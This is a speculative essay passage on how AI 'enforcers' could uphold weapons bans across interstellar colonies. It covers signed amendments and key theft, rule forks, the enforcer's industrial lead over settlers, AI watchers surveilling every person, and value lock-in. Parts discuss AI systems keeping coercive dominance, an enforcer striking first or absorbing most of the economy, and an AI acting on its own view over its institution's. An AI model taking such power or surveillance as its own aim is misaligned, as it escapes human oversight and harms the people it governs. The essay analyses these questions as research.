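A vote takes 150 years because the proposal, the votes and the result each take 50 years to travel. Sending votes directly between colonies would save no time, since colonies on opposite edges are 100 light-years apart. If a colony at the edge makes the proposal, the process takes 200 years.

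If each colony applied a change as soon as the news arrived, a colony four light-years from the centre would switch 46 years before one at the edge. If the change legalised the self-assembling mirror film, a ship could leave the nearer colony with a lawful cargo and arrive at a colony where the enforcer has to destroy it.

A future start date avoids this. The centre announces in year 0 that the film will become legal in year 60, every colony hears by year 50, and all of them switch together. The extra ten years leave time to repeat a message that arrives damaged. Each colony can keep the calendar on its own, because clocks at stars moving at 30 kilometres per second relative to one another drift apart by only about eight seconds in 50 years. The drawback is that the nearer colony spends 56 years enforcing a ban it knows is out of date.

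This is tolerable for a new freedom but dangerous for a new ban. If the centre learns that a certain machine could trigger vacuum decay, each colony should stop building it as soon as the warning arrives, even if other colonies have not yet heard. The warning would also tell people what to build. The centre could encrypt it so that only enforcers could read it, but settlers might guess which machine it banned from what the enforcers started looking for.

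Sending every warning through the centre can delay it by decades. Suppose a colony at the edge discovers a danger and has a neighbour five light-years away. A direct warning takes five years, while one that goes to the centre and back takes about a century. Enforcers therefore need to be able to act on a neighbour's warning before the centre approves it.

### Ships that outrun their own rules

A ship carries the rules that were in force when it left. If it travels at a fraction v of the speed of light and the centre sends an amendment T years after its departure, the message catches up after

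t = T / (1 − v)

years, because by then the ship and the message have covered the same distance, vt = t − T. The table shows this for an amendment sent 100 years after departure.

| Speed of the ship | Message catches up after | Distance from home by then | Time on the ship's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 111 years | 11 light-years | 111 years |
| 50% | 200 years | 100 light-years | 173 years |
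| 90% | 1,000 years | 900 light-years | 436 years |
| 99% | 10,000 years | 9,900 light-years | 1,411 years |

Most ships would stop well short of the 9,900 light-years it would take a message to catch them, but the delay still matters when they land. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of light speed to a star 1,000 light-years away would arrive after 1,010 years, and the amendment would arrive 90 years later. The enforcer would work from the old rules for those 90 years, while it was establishing its dominance.

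The same arithmetic applies to a whole wave of settlement. If the frontier advances at a fraction v of light speed, news that reaches it in year t left home in year t(1 − v). At 99 per cent of light speed, the newest colonies in year 10,000 will have received only the first 100 years of amendments. At half of light speed, they will have received the first 5,000 years. Founders who expect to correct many mistakes therefore have a reason to limit the speed of expansion.

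### Waiting or acting on different rules

Engineers who keep copies of a database in several cities face the same problem over much shorter distances. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot guarantee three desirable properties at once. This became known as the CAP theorem after Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it. The three properties are:

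- **Consistency:** once a change is complete, anyone who asks gets the new value or a later one.
- **Availability:** every working computer answers every request.
- **Partition tolerance:** the service keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

The proof starts with the computers divided into two groups and every message between the groups lost. Somebody changes a rule in one group, and availability requires that group to complete the change. Later, somebody asks the other group what the rule is. The computers there have received the same messages as if nothing had changed, so they must answer with the old rule, which breaks consistency. They could avoid this only by not answering, which breaks availability.

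Messages between colonies are usually late rather than lost, which makes the choice between consistency and availability less severe but doesn't remove it. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) treats a broken connection as one with infinite delay. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), some levels of consistency require operations to take longer as network delay grows. For colonies within 50 light-years of a centre, such operations can take decades.

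Setting a rule change's start date 50 years ahead gives the change time to reach enforcers before it takes effect, so they can answer questions about the current rules immediately. But a colony that missed the message would keep enforcing the old rule after the start date without knowing that anything was wrong.

Clocks and numbered messages can reveal a missing amendment. Gilbert and Lynch describe a central computer that gives each change the next number and keeps resending it until every other computer confirms receipt. A computer may use an old value while messages are being lost, but only for a limited time after the connection recovers. The centre could also send a notice every year, even when nothing had changed, stating which version of the rules would apply 60 years later. A colony without a notice for the current year would know that it might be missing an amendment.

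The enforcer would then have to choose between waiting and carrying on under rules that might be out of date. It could decide case by case, since work on a giant accelerator could be suspended until contact resumed but the air supply could not. Because the centre might have been destroyed, the founders would have to set a period of silence after which the colony returned to normal under the last version of the rules it had received. Somebody could then block a new ban by jamming the signal until that period ended.

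### Four ways to authorise a change

The founders could let nobody amend the rules, or they could give that power to one centre, to the colonies together, or to each colony within limits. Every option except the first requires signing keys, like those the enforcers use for their votes.

| Design | Time to change a rule everywhere | Resistance to capture | If a key is lost | If a key is stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
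| Fixed core | Never | Very high after launch | There is no key | There is no key |
| Signed updates from one centre | 50 years | Low, since whoever controls the centre controls every colony | Amendment stops for good | The thief can rewrite the rules everywhere |
| Ratification by colonies | 150 years | High, unless many colonies fall or share a flaw | One colony loses its vote | The thief gains one vote |
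| Local amendment within fixed limits | Days or months, but only in one colony | Low in that colony, but the limits still hold | The colony's local rules freeze | The thief can change that colony's rules up to the limits |

Nobody can change a fixed core, so it is safe from later tyrants and thieves, but every mistake in it is permanent. It would suit a short ban that the founders understood very well, but not a list of dangerous technologies, which will be incomplete when the ships leave.

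Signed updates from one centre are the fastest way to correct a flaw in every colony, and for the same reason a stolen signing key would do the most damage. A message cancelling the key cannot overtake a forged amendment, because both travel at the speed of light. If the forgery lifts a weapons ban and the centre discovers the theft five years after it went out, the cancellation reaches each colony five years after the forgery did, which might be enough time to build a weapon.

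Splitting the key among several holders reduces the danger. The next table assumes that each key has a 1 per cent chance of being lost and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that nobody can amend | Chance that thieves can amend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 1 in 2.9 million |
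| 5 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 480 million |

Requiring more signatures makes it harder for a thief to steal enough keys to change the rules, but it also makes it more likely that accidental loss of keys will end all amendment. The founders should probably lean towards more signatures, because a stolen key could expose every colony to a galaxy-wide risk, while a lost one would leave the existing rules in place. A single coup could capture all seven key holders if they live in one city, but if they live around different stars, collecting their signatures for an amendment takes years.

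A long notice period is a better defence against key theft. If enforcers refuse to loosen any ban until 100 years after they receive the amendment, even a colony at the edge has time to ask the centre whether the message is genuine and hear the answer. The centre must use a different key for its answer, or the thief could forge the answer too, and if no answer arrives, the old ban should stay in force. An honest centre would have to set its start dates at least 150 years ahead to give the farthest colonies a full century's notice.

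New bans could still take effect on arrival, but they need limits too. A forged ban on air-recycling machines could kill a colony. A saboteur could also disguise a weaker rule as a new ban, for example by forbidding enforcers to enter hospitals and then building a banned weapon in one. So an emergency ban might be allowed only to pause settlers' work, not to restrict enforcers, and might lapse unless the centre confirmed it.

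Ratification by the colonies protects against a captured centre, because whoever seized it would still need the votes of most colonies. However, if the enforcers cast the votes, a shared flaw could make them all approve the same bad amendment. If the settlers vote, their opinions will differ more, but many may want to weaken the ban that restrains them. Requiring approval from both groups would make a bad change less likely, but it would also let either group block a necessary one.

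The founders would also have to decide how to count colonies that no longer answer. If the rules require approval from two-thirds of all the colonies ever founded, enough may die out over the millennia to make amendments impossible. If the rules count only the votes that arrive, an attacker can shrink the electorate by jamming its opponents' messages. A faction could also found dozens of tiny colonies to gain votes.

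Letting each colony amend its own rules is the only design that allows a response to a new danger within months. A colony could decide how often to inspect a factory or add an unfamiliar machine to its watch list. But this power has to be strictly limited, because someone who seizes a single colony could endanger the whole galaxy. A local government could also abuse its power to add prohibitions, for instance by declaring its opponents' radios dangerous.

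These designs can be combined. The founders could keep the few most important bans in a fixed core, let colonies adjust inspections locally, have the centre send warnings, and require ratification with long notice for anything that loosens a ban. The system would then be quick to respond to a new weapon but slow to legalise an old one. However, a ban adopted by mistake could burden the settlers for 150 years after everybody had recognised the mistake.

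### Rulings from the centre

Someone who cannot change the text of a rule may still change what it means. If an interpreter decides that nothing alive can be a weapon, the ban on self-replicating weapons no longer covers living things, just as if it had been amended to exclude them. Controlling the interpreters is therefore almost as useful to an attacker as stealing the signing key.

Finnveden and colleagues nevertheless favour central interpreters where distance allows, partly because one centre could put far more resources into getting each answer right than each outpost could alone. Supervisors could also split the job of checking an AI into two simpler checks, testing whether it can predict what the interpreters would say and whether it is motivated to act on that prediction. The first is easy to verify because the interpreters can give the actual answer.

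This division remains useful when the ruling comes too late to decide the case. An enforcer 50 light-years away could predict how the centre would rule on the mirror film, act on its prediction and send the evidence home. The ruling would arrive a century later. If the colony had sent a thousand cases and 980 of the rulings matched the enforcer's predictions, it would know its enforcer had misjudged the centre about 2 per cent of the time, and it could use the rulings to train or test later judges. For a colony at Proxima Centauri, a ruling would take about eight and a half years, which may be soon enough for a project that can safely wait.

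An enforcer that aims to follow the centre also has a reason to ask when it is unsure. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an AI which merely shares most of the institution's goals might act on its own view instead.

The several interpreters proposed to avoid a single point of failure would catch an error in one of them. They would protect less well against capture, because interpreters close enough to settle disagreements quickly may also be close enough for one army to seize. Placing them around different stars would protect them, but if they were five light-years apart, each question and reply would take ten years. They would also need different designs to guard against a shared flaw.

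Jordan Stone imagines amendments spreading from a central position at the speed of light, like a software update. As knowledge of physics or morality improved, the centre would send the AI in each star system briefings on new dangers and revisions to moral theory. Stone sees a trade-off between permanently ruling out every known catastrophe and staying able to adapt. He also acknowledges that a central anchor for everyone's values would be a dangerous single point of failure.

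The enforcer could treat a warning about a danger as evidence and act on it quickly, but require the full ratification process for a revision of moral theory. A colony can check much of a warning about strange matter against its own physics, and it loses little by pausing a few experiments in the meantime. It has no comparable test for a claim that some group of minds no longer matters morally.

### When two rulebooks are both valid

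A fork occurs when two colonies hold incompatible rulebooks that both carry valid signatures. Someone who stole signing keys might sign a second version of an amendment, or a civil war might leave two governments at the centre, each with enough keys to sign. The centre could also cause a fork by accident if it sent version 12 to some colonies, found a mistake and sent the others a corrected version under the same number.

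Each amendment could include the checksum of the previous version, so that two colonies comparing their records could detect a fork and find exactly where it began. But they could not tell from the checksums which branch was legitimate, since both would have valid signatures.

In the example with a radius of 50 light-years, colonies on opposite edges could receive different versions in year 50 and learn of the conflict in year 150, when messages from the other side arrived. A start date at least 150 years ahead would therefore give every colony time to discover the conflict before either version took effect. The founders could add a rule that if two valid versions have the same number, neither takes effect and every colony keeps the last version they had in common.

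This rule has two drawbacks. Anyone with a stolen key could block every amendment by signing a contradictory version of each. A saboteur could also release the contradictory version so late that it reached some colonies before the amendment's start date and others after it. Colonies that received it in time would reject the amendment, while the rest would adopt it. The methods that enforcers use to reach agreement despite traitors could prevent this split, but each extra round of messages could take up to a century.

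Some forks in the rules would last thousands of years before anybody noticed. When the two branches met, they might combine their lists of forbidden acts and obey both. This would work if each branch had banned a different weapon, but not if one required enforcers to inspect every home and the other forbade them to enter homes. The founders would need to choose a way to settle such conflicts before launch, because afterwards neither branch would have a reason to accept the other's method.

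A fork is most dangerous if each enforcer concludes that the other has betrayed the founders. Both would be loyal, well armed and certain that they held the true rules, so they could start the kind of war between colonies that the regime is intended to prevent. The founding copy should therefore include the knowledge that forks can happen and that a different signed rulebook does not prove treason.

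### Colonies that no message can ever reach

Within the Milky Way, any message can eventually reach any colony, however fast the two are moving apart. In the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, one participant suggested that probes flying apart at almost the speed of light might escape each other's disasters for good. Another replied that velocities do not simply add up. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7 times the speed of light move apart, as measured from either one, at (0.7 + 0.7) / (1 + 0.7²), or about 0.94 times the speed of light, so a signal from one can still reach the other.

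The expansion of space can cut colonies off permanently, but only at distances far greater than the size of a galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that a signal sent today could never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light-years away. Light would take infinitely long to reach that boundary. A reply is possible only from within half that distance. About three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within our reach pass beyond it each year.

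Ord's limits assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the same boundary at a redshift of about 1.8 (redshift is the stretching of light by the expansion). Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are therefore already beyond it.

Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, worked out what this means for a civilisation that spreads from galaxy to galaxy at a constant speed v. If R is the greatest distance that light sent now can ever cover, colonies that can exchange n successive messages with home, sending the first themselves, lie within vR / (1 + vn) of home. They are a fraction 1 / (1 + vn)³ of all the colonies the civilisation will ever found. The table applies his formula to one and two messages.

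| Speed of expansion | Colonies that can ever send a message home | Colonies that can also receive a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 75% | 58% |
| 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 13% |
| Almost 100% | 13% | 4% |

At high speeds, then, most colonies could never both vote and learn the result. They could receive amendments for a while, but the centre would never find out whether they had obeyed. Even where conversation is possible, the number of exchanges is limited. Olson estimates that the Milky Way and a settlement in the Perseus-Pisces supercluster, about 230 million light-years away, could exchange about 70 messages before the end of time. Each vote takes three messages, so they could complete about 23 votes.

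The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, 55 galaxies that gravity holds together. According to Ord, the expansion of the universe will isolate the group from all others in about 150 billion years. Until then, a war or an ideology could spread between civilisations in different groups. Afterwards, a disaster in one group could not reach another, and Ord suggests that each could have much more freedom to run its own affairs.

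The main reason for shared rules therefore weakens as amendment becomes impossible. If a message sent now from the centre can never reach a distant galaxy, then by symmetry nothing that happens there now can ever affect the centre, not even a bubble of vacuum decay. But there is no sharp border between safe and dangerous regions, because a galaxy the centre cannot reach may still endanger galaxies in between, which the centre may still be able to reach. Each region would need to share rules with its neighbours long after it had lost touch with the founders.

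A distant colony would also keep any mistake in its rules that it could not correct itself. If its founding rules ignored the suffering of digital minds and allowed no local change, nobody outside could ever help those minds. The founders would have plenty of time to look for such mistakes before sending ships beyond the Local Group. Ord estimates that a million-year delay would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

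## Whether the enforcer can stay stronger than the colony

An enforcer with perfect goals and a valid rulebook can still lose to a stronger colony. Suppose its judges find that a factory is making self-replicating weapons and order it to stop. If the enforcer controls the factory's power supply, it can shut the factory down. But if the settlers control the power and have more armed robots, they can carry on, and the enforcer can only record the offence and report it to other stars. The colony is then as free to start a galaxy-wide catastrophe as if no enforcer had landed.

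### What a colony can build before help arrives

The enforcer could call for help, but a fleet coming from 4.25 light-years away at half the speed of light would arrive 12.75 years after the call was sent. How much the rebels can do in that time depends on how fast their industry grows.

Economies on Earth take decades to double, but automated ones might grow much faster. *The industrial explosion*, a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, estimates that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology if AI did all the thinking. They describe the note as rough and have limited confidence in its conclusions. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure from US input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth* also gives roughly yearly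 doubling, but it uses input-output tables too, so it is not independent confirmation. A new colony would probably grow more slowly at first, because the tables describe an economy that already has every industry, and settlers would have only what they brought with them on the ship.

| Growth of the rebels' industry | By the time help arrives at half of light speed (12.75 years) | At a tenth of light speed (46.75 years) |
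|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.9 times as large | 10 times |
| Doubles every ten years | 2.4 times | 26 times |
| Doubles every year | 6,900 times | 10¹⁴ times |

If the rebels' industry doubled every year, a fleet that could have crushed the revolt on the day of the call would arrive 12.75 years later to face 6,900 times as much industry. The fleet could build its own factories at the edge of the system, but they would never catch up if they only doubled as fast as the rebels' factories. If the rebels' industry grew by 5 per cent a year, a fleet about twice as strong as the one needed on the day of the call would be enough. It would still arrive too late if the rebels finished their weapon in less than 12.75 years.

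Knowledge travels faster than ships, so other colonies could keep sending the enforcer new designs for weapons and sensors without waiting for a distress call. The designs would help only if the enforcer had the factories to build them.

### Falling behind by one percentage point a year

The enforcer's capital consists of its factories, power plants, robots and weapons. If this grows at a continuous rate r while the rest of the colony grows at a rate g, the enforcer's relative strength after t years is

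R(t) = R(0) × e^(−(g − r)t).

If the enforcer's strength grows one percentage point a year more slowly than the settlers', its relative strength falls tenfold in ln 10 / 0.01, or about 230 years. An enforcer that starts out ten times as strong as the settlers is their equal by then, and after 460 years it has a tenth of their strength. Almost any permanent gap in growth rates is too large for a regime that should last thousands of years.

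The enforcer can avoid this by holding a constant share of the economy. To hold 20 per cent of an economy that grows by 5 per cent a year, it must gain new capital worth 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent of the colony's total capital, every year. Its own factories can supply part of this. If they grow by a fraction r a year, it must take a yearly levy from the settlers of s(g − r) of all capital, where s is the enforcer's share and g is the growth rate of the whole economy.

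| Enforcer's share | Growth of the economy | New capital needed each year | Levy if its own factories grow one point more slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% of the total | 0.2% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 0.6% |

If the colony's capital is worth four years of its output, 1 per cent of that capital is 4 per cent of a year's output. Many states tax far more heavily, but these settlers would be paying for weapons that somebody may use against them, and they could not dismiss the tax collector. They would also have to pay more if the colony grew faster, because faster growth requires a stronger enforcer.

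An enforcer that supplied itself entirely from its own factories would need no tax, but it would compete with the settlers for ore, sunlight and orbits. It might become both the colony's police force and its largest company. The founders could instead require every builder of a power station to hand over one unit in five, but settlers born centuries later would have as little say in this tax in kind as in any other tax. Finnveden and colleagues point out, however, that an institution can prevent revolutions and still let people change things by voting. The settlers could decide who pays, for example, as long as the total stayed above a fixed minimum.

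An enforcer with 20 per cent of the capital dominates only while the holders of the other 80 per cent are divided or mostly unarmed. If settlers with 40 per cent of the capital joined forces, they would need to turn half of it into weapons to match a fully armed enforcer. That would take time, and the enforcer might notice.

### The case for lasting dominance

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could remain stable for millions of years. They assume that it is already dominant, that it can make any number of reliably aligned AIs, and that these AIs try to survive and keep coercive power.

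Natural disasters are the easier threat, because Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI institution to survive most of those that could kill humans. They cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. At that rate, the chance over a million years would be 63 per cent. Asteroids and volcanoes do global damage mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not infect machines, and error correction would prevent nearly all the random copying mistakes that a computer virus would need to evolve by itself.

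Hostile people would have to attack the institution, because it runs on its own AIs and a strike could not bring it down. To show that it could stop them, Finnveden and colleagues imagine a loyal AI watching each person all the time, though they admit this is far more than stability probably requires. The AIs would make mistakes, but a serious plot would involve many suspicious steps, and the institution could learn from each mistake it noticed.

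In 2022, renting eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues think that together these probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. Running an AI watcher around the clock would therefore have cost about $88,000 a year. They report that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At the slowest rate, the watcher would cost about $400 a year after three decades.

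They are less certain about the minimum amount of control, but they think the institution might need tight control over only two things: whether others acquire extremely destructive power, and whether they leave for regions it does not govern. The institution would be so far ahead that it could easily detect a rival trying to build up enough defences to resist it. A rival trying to destroy it would have to hit copies all over the world at once, and any civilisation that wanted to survive would need to prevent destruction on that scale anyway.

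The institution would probably not need to control what the population believed, because it would not depend on their loyalty. Finnveden and colleagues say it might still have to suppress technologies that would make its AIs obsolete and arguments that could corrupt them.

### An enforcer that starts with one ship

The argument covers how an institution could keep dominance, but not how an enforcer would gain it in a new colony. If the enforcer lands with 5 per cent of the capital and its capital grows as fast as everyone else's, its share will stay at 5 per cent. To reach half, its capital has to grow 19-fold relative to the settlers'. If its growth rate is one percentage point a year higher than theirs, this takes about 294 years, during which the settlers could overpower it.

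On a starship, an enforcer that controls the reactor and the air supply is dominant even if it has only a few robots. The founders therefore have to make sure that the enforcer has control of both before departure and keeps it as the colony expands.

Watching a small colony is also easy, at least at first, since 10,000 settlers need only 10,000 individual watchers. But if the settlers also run a million AI workers, and each needs a watcher of similar size, surveillance uses half the colony's computing power. Finnveden and colleagues expect surveillance to take a small share of computing power because they assume loyal AIs far outnumber humans and all other AIs. In a colony, the enforcer would have to supply most of the AI workers itself or watch only the few activities that could threaten it.

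It would have several ways to establish and protect its lead.

Arriving first gives the enforcer a bigger advantage the faster its industry grows. If it lands ten years before the settlers with the same equipment they will bring, and its industry doubles every year, it will have 1,024 times as much capital as they do when they arrive. At 5 per cent annual growth, it will have only 1.6 times as much. The founders could send the enforcer ahead in its own ship, which would be lighter without passengers.

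The enforcer could also decide what the settlers build with by running the first factories. It could sell them farm machinery and houses but keep the machines that make other machines. The settlers would then depend on it until they could make such machines themselves, and they would have a strong incentive to learn how.

Launch sites and large energy sources are easier to control than workshops because there are fewer of them. Someone who owns the main power stations can shut down a forbidden factory without attacking it. But in the discussion of *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one commenter noted that the most efficient giant structures in space might be easy targets because they cannot dodge. An enforcer that relied entirely on one huge field of solar collectors could lose it quickly, so it would need smaller reserves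 elsewhere.

The enforcer could save effort by watching production bottlenecks, the few plants that make something every dangerous project needs. Ten chip factories are much easier to inspect than a million workshops. This advantage may not last. Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology, tiny machines that could build almost any structure physics allows, to eventually replace robot factories. If every household had such machines, the enforcer would have no bottleneck to watch.

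The enforcer could cap the resources anyone else may own. Stone suggested in 2026 setting the cap at the smallest amount with which a civilisation could start a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Only the enforcer would then have a legal right to enough resources to defeat a civilisation that exceeded the cap. He was thinking of dangers such as strange matter and vacuum decay, which might take enormous amounts of energy to create. He set aside self-replicating spacecraft, which might not need so much energy.

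Within one colony, the enforcer could apply the same idea to cities and companies, but it would need both a fixed cap, based on what is dangerous, and a percentage cap, based on what the enforcer can defeat. The percentage cap alone would not be enough, because 1 per cent of an economy that has grown a thousandfold is ten times the original economy.

### How the settlers could overtake it

Settlers might build up industry in secret. Suppose they hide a factory with a thousandth of the enforcer's capacity in an asteroid, and it doubles every year. If the enforcer's own industry has stopped growing, the hidden factory catches up in ten years, or in twenty if it starts at a millionth. The settlers cannot hide the factory's waste heat for long, because the heat doubles each time energy use does, and infrared telescopes could detect it. So the enforcer would need to survey the whole system every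 few years and keep expanding its own industry. A small workshop might still escape notice, and it might be enough to build one self-replicating machine.

A better AI would be easier to hide than a rival industry. If it made its owners' capital grow ten percentage points a year faster than the enforcer's, and they began with 1 per cent as much, they would catch up in about 46 years. The enforcer can guard the chip factories and look for computers that use unusual amounts of power, but a more efficient way of training AI would leave less to find. Other colonies could send the enforcer an improved version of itself, but this would protect its lead only if the new version arrived in time and was still aligned.

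Actors who each stay within an ownership cap can still form a coalition to match the enforcer. If the enforcer holds 20 per cent and nobody else may hold more than 1 per cent, a coalition needs at least 20 members. With a cap of 0.1 per cent, it needs at least 200. A bigger conspiracy is harder to keep secret. If each member has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of exposing the plot, the chance of exposure within a year is 18 per cent with 20 members and 87 per cent with 200.

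But many people join together for harmless reasons. Stone worried that civilisations might want to merge because they share a culture, and he concluded that the enforcer would probably have to oversee communications and draw borders. In a colony, this could mean reading private messages and stopping two towns from merging. The enforcer could intrude less by letting the towns merge their schools and hospitals but not their power stations.

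Settlers who could not defeat the enforcer might leave for an unclaimed star, build there without limits, and perhaps return. If their ship left at a tenth of the speed of light and the enforcer found out five years later, a pursuer sent immediately at twice that speed would catch them ten years after their departure, one light-year out. If the enforcer cannot catch a ship, it can try to land another enforcer at the destination first. Finnveden and colleagues think unauthorised departures would probably stop being dangerous once the institution had claimed all the space anyone could reach. Until then, every frontier colony has unclaimed stars nearby, and even one ship that escapes could be dangerous.

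The settlers could also tamper with the enforcer's hardware, which might be easier than matching its strength. Capturing weapons weakens one side and arms the other. If the enforcer has 20 units of strength and the rebels have 12, seizing five of the enforcer's units leaves it with 15 against 17. The enforcer can design its weapons to work only with signatures from several sites, so that thieves can't use them. It can also keep its chip factories, spare parts and repair robots under its own control. A successful hack could bypass these protections and turn the whole arsenal against the enforcer, and Finnveden and colleagues have no firm answer to that danger.

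Political capture could take generations and might never involve a crime. The settlers' government might first advise on the enforcer's budget, later approve it, and eventually trim it. Suppose the enforcer's only source of new capital is a 1 per cent levy, and the government halves the levy in a year of poor harvests. The enforcer's share of the economy then drifts from 20 per cent towards 10 per cent, reaching about 12 per cent after 30 years. By then the enforcer can no longer defeat a coalition that it could once have beaten easily, even though nobody has attacked it.

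The founders could guard against this by fixing a minimum levy that no local vote can change and telling the enforcer to resist any cut below it. But an enforcer that sees its strength declining may do better to fight now than later, and settlers who know this have a reason to strike first. Publishing a clear minimum before the settlers leave would make such a war less likely because both sides would know which cuts the enforcer would tolerate. The enforcer could also respond in stages, for example by refusing to license new power stations until the settlers paid what they owed.

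### Competitors that accept no limits

Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect restrained actors to fall behind. Some competition, such as an arms race, is bad for everyone involved, and the competitors can agree to stop. He is more worried about agents he calls "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy for something else could not match their speed, and no agreement would help, because the locusts enjoy the waste.

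Less extreme competitors could have similar advantages. Carlsmith mentions agents that are willing to lie or cause suffering, have no fragile humans to protect, or save money by not guarding against changes in their own values. An enforcer, by contrast, has to pay for backups, panels of judges and constant testing. It cannot destroy a habitat full of innocent people to kill one weapon-maker, and it may have to use a slower AI because a faster one would be harder to trust.

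The counter-argument is that an AI can pursue any goal equally well. Carlsmith discusses this as the "strategy-stealing assumption", a name he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of creating happiness can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they finally use them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AIs are equally good at gaining resources and power whatever their final goals, some values would mostly stop outcompeting others. The enforcer could then copy its rivals' investments and keep its share of resources.

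The enforcer might even grow faster than ordinary settlers, because it can reinvest almost everything it produces, while they spend much of their output on homes, schools and art. If it grew one percentage point a year faster than they did, its share of the colony's economy would rise from 20 to 71 per cent in 230 years. The founders would therefore need to set a maximum for that share as well as a minimum, or the enforcer would gradually take over most of the economy.

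The counter-argument is much weaker against a group that will do anything to win. It shows that a different final goal need not slow an AI down, but the enforcer is handicapped because it cannot copy strategies that its own rules forbid. Carlsmith also doubts that agents with good values can always match their competitors. His remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful, if necessary by limiting growth, settlement and military strength, although he finds that degree of control frightening. The enforcer would therefore have to act while a dangerous competitor is still small.

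How much slower the enforcer can grow than its rivals and still stay stronger depends on its initial lead and on how long growth continues. A colony that starts with a gigawatt of power can double its energy use about 58 times before it needs the entire output of a star like the Sun. That takes 58 years if it doubles every year and about 830 years at 5 per cent growth. If each doubling takes the enforcer 10 per cent longer, it completes only about 53 while its rivals complete 58, and its strength relative to theirs falls by a factor of almost 40, whether growth is fast or slow. An enforcer that landed with ten times its rivals' capital would have lost its lead, while one that landed with a thousand times as much would still be about 26 times stronger when the star's energy ran short. After that, nobody in the system could outgrow it by using more power, unless they found a more efficient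 technology or brought in energy from another star.

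## Narrow restraint or the lock-in of a whole set of values

An enforcer that no coalition in the colony can defeat could use the same sensors, power stations and armed robots to uphold a weapons ban or to make everybody follow one religion. Founders who want only a few prohibitions would therefore have to build something capable of imposing a whole way of life and prevent it from doing so.

### What counts as lock-in

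Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the future as locked in at a certain moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. They judge this from the viewpoint of an imagined observer who knows much more than we do, as if from watching millions of similar civilisations, but still cannot foresee the weather or the exact DNA of future people.

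Value lock-in occurs when the range of values held by powerful actors shrinks sharply and none of them is likely to adopt a value from outside what remains. Finnveden and colleagues also use the term for a state that ends after millions of years, as long as it substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord says lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is supposed to make the change. Suppose the settlers want to lift a ban but cannot, and the enforcer could lift it at any time but never will. Whether the ban is locked in under Ord's definition depends on whether the enforcer's options count. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition it is locked in, because an informed observer can predict that it will stay.

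Finnveden and colleagues admit that their preferred definition has its own weakness. It covers both a ruler who rashly freezes his current opinions and a thoughtful society that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to, because it has already reflected for so long.

The definition of value lock-in also needs care in a colony, where the enforcer is the most powerful actor. Taken literally, the definition might already cover an enforcer that will never stop opposing three weapons. It is more useful to ask how much of the colony's future remains open. If the enforcer opposes only three weapons, nobody can predict what the settlers will believe in ten thousand years or how they will govern themselves, but an observer could predict most of that if the enforcer also had fixed views on marriage, worship and the purpose of life.

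### From three weapons to a full account of the good

| Regime | What it rules out | What the enforcer has to judge | What the settlers still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a few weapons | For example, self-replicating weapons | Whether a machine is one of them | Almost everything |
| Ord's common constitution | Hostile acts between settlements, advanced weapons for such acts, improper seizure of territory | Intentions, and who has a fair claim to an empty star system | Their internal affairs |
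| Floor against extreme suffering | Torture, slavery, simulated minds in agony | Which beings can suffer, and how badly | How to live above the floor |
| Full account of the good | Anything worse than the best available choice | Every important question | Very little |

Ord sketched the constitution in the discussion of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Each regime in the table relies on vaguer terms than the one before it. Engineers could mostly agree whether a machine copies itself, but two colonies might never agree whether a fleet is hostile. Ord's wording would forbid seizing territory "in inappropriate ways", which leaves the enforcer to decide what is appropriate. A floor against suffering requires a theory of which computer programs are conscious.

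The broadest regime depends on choosing the right moral theory. Stone said in the same discussion that a government devoted to all living things might fill the universe with suffering animals, while a utilitarian one might fill it with happiness machines. He did not know whether the happiness machines would be a bad result.

Narrow rules could also allow serious moral wrongs. If they banned only three weapons, a colony could keep slaves forever. Ord's constitution might even protect the slave owners, because a neighbour that sent warships to free the slaves would be committing a hostile act.

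### Monitors that only raise an alarm

Jacob Watts, another participant in the discussion, thought that creating a godlike AI would be a bad way to prevent these catastrophes. He imagined a more distributed system that looks for a few dangers, such as preparations for vacuum decay, and instantly deletes everything else it sees. The system could only alert others, who would decide what to do and use any necessary force. Scrutiny would vary with the danger, so the head of a company doing automated research on dangerous technology might face much more oversight than poor farmers, whose diaries nobody needs to read.

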